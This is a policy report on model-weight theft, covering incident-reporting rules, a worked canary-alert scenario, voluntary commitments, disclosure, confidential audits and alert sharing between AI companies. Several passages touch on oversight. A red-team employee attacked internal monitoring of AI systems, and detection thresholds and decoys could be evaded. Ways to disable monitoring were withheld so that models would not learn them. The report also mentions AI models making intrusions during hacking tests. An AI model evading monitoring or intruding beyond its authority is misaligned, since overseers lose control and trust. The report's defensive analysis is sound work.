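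Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for new laws, recommends closing the gap in the American rules. Its definition of a critical incident includes "unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights", with no mention of injury. Developers would have 15 days to report a theft after discovering it or having facts that gave them good reason to believe it had happened.

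### A canary fires, but nothing is known to be missing

Suppose an AI company plants a canary key, a fake credential that triggers an alert when used, beside the real credentials for its checkpoint store. Someone in another country then tries to use it. The company knows that this person, or someone who passed on the key, has read a file on one of its machines. It doesn't know whether they also took the real credentials or used them to copy weights.

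By Tuesday, investigators have found that one of the real credentials was used to read a whole checkpoint on Sunday. They can't tell whether the data left the network, because the traffic records for that period are incomplete. On Friday, the police find the weights on a seized computer. Nobody has been harmed. The table shows how reporting duties would probably apply as the evidence improves.

| Rule | Monday: canary used | Tuesday: checkpoint read | Friday: theft confirmed |
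|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | No | No |
| New York, from 2027 | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| EU code | Probably not | Probably, within 5 days | Yes, within 5 days |
| US rules for listed companies | Only if the intrusion is material | Probably material | Almost certainly material |
| Anthropic's proposal | No | Yes, if the company has good reason to believe the weights left | Yes, within 15 days |

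The rules for listed companies apply to Google and Meta, and have applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026. A company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and it can't unreasonably delay that decision. An intrusion that only endangers confidential information can be material, even without proof that anything was copied. But the rule is meant to protect investors, so the public notice may contain little that helps another AI company look for the same intruder.

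If the machine also held personal data, EU privacy law could require a report within 72 hours. Contracts with customers or governments might require one sooner.

Probably none of the AI rules would require a report on Monday, when a warning would be most useful to other companies. A better rule would require a report when a company can't explain a canary alert within a day or two and the alert came from a system with a route to the weights. Requiring a report for every canary alert would be excessive, because many are set off by accident. The company could report confidentially and withdraw the report if the cause turned out to be harmless, such as a forgotten scanner.

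Meanwhile, the company should save its logs, record when it learned each fact, and decide who will judge whether a report is due. Several of the deadlines depend on when the company became aware of the breach or had reason to believe one had occurred. A company that investigates slowly may therefore get a later deadline, which rewards poor detection.

### The White House accord

Six companies have also accepted voluntary federal commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

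The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. This can work if the first month is spent on access and planning, but the auditors' contracts should be broad enough to cover whatever the standards contain. To be useful against theft, the standards would have to include tests of detection as well as lists of controls, because a company can truthfully report that it has a monitoring system even if nobody responds to its alerts.

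### How much companies should disclose

Companies often withhold security details to avoid helping intruders. The August report lists ten controls with caveats, but Anthropic redacted the caveats for six of the controls without saying which six. An outside reader can't tell whether the redacted caveats apply to minor controls or to the limits on outgoing data. Anthropic also withheld simple ways to disable its monitoring, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. That is a good reason, since a model that had read about these methods might use them.

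Outsiders have still learned a lot from disclosure. The August report includes what appears to be Anthropic's own account of the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April. It says contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, and that the route had been open for several weeks. These details help explain how the group could use the model once it knew where to look, which press accounts in April had left unclear.

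Partial disclosure tends to raise further questions. After Anthropic described its models' intrusions during hacking tests, the office of Rep. Casar of the US House of Representatives wrote in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully explained which period and tests its search covered. The office also asked what Anthropic had disclosed to governments and affected parties. Anthropic has since said it will regularly publish findings about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

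The dispute is easier to settle for some details than for others. A thief who knows the exact threshold of a traffic alert can stay just below it, and one who knows where a decoy is can avoid it. A company gives away much less by saying only that it has decoys. The Tularosa experiment suggests that a general warning does little to help an intruder. Past results are also fairly safe to publish, such as how many simulated thefts the company detected and how long detection took.

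### Confidential audits

An auditor with confidential access could check the details that a company can't safely publish. METR's work at Anthropic is a precedent. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The public learned that the weaknesses existed, but not how to exploit them.

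Under Anthropic's June proposals, large developers would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's passage. The evaluator would see unredacted risk reports, ask questions, and publish an opinion on the company's reasoning and redactions. This goes further than Anthropic's current policy, which often lets the company avoid a full outside review. Developers would also have to give a government agency detailed security documents on request. They would test their defences against outsiders and insiders, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them.

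An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. To reduce this problem, Anthropic suggests that governments rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, perhaps with money from a common industry fund. It also plans to publish, by 15 December 2026, a proposal on *embedded evaluators*, who would have deeper access to a company's models and internal information than outside reviewers usually get.

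An auditor could check a company's theft detection by secretly running realistic tests, such as using a canary key or sending a harmless file the size of a checkpoint to an outside server. Suppose the company detects each of 30 tests within 15 minutes. If its true detection rate were 90%, it would do this only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). The auditor could publish the result without revealing any thresholds or decoys. The result would apply only to thefts like those in the tests, so it would not show that the company could detect theft by a state using new methods.

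Audits also need to check that controls are switched on. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran roughly 133 million exchanges in vendors' traffic without its blocking filters for biological weapons. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. A later review of the saved transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. A test request that should have triggered the filters could have exposed the fault on the first day.

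### Sharing alerts between companies

An intruder who attacks one AI company may well try others. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* proposed that AI labs share security information with one another and with government, as banks and other critical industries do. Anthropic's June proposals include channels through which companies would report the distillation attacks they detect to both an agency and their competitors. Companies could use a similar channel to send alerts about stolen credentials and attempts to access model weights.

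In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence for a week before realising they were investigating the same incident. A shared confidential system for comparing server names and times might have helped them make the connection sooner.

After a canary alert, a company could share the logged details of the request that triggered it, so others could search their own logs for the same signs. It would not need to reveal where it had planted the canary or what else was on the machine. Attackers often change addresses, so a report that arrives after the 15 days California allows might be useful only for searching old records.

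Companies may not want to share alerts, which can embarrass them, reveal something about a customer or turn out to be false. A competitor might also leak an alert, which could warn the intruder. A neutral body could reduce these risks by removing the company's name before passing an alert on, and by asking recipients only whether they had seen a match. Companies would still need to report confirmed thefts to a regulator, since they could otherwise share minor alerts and keep serious ones to themselves.
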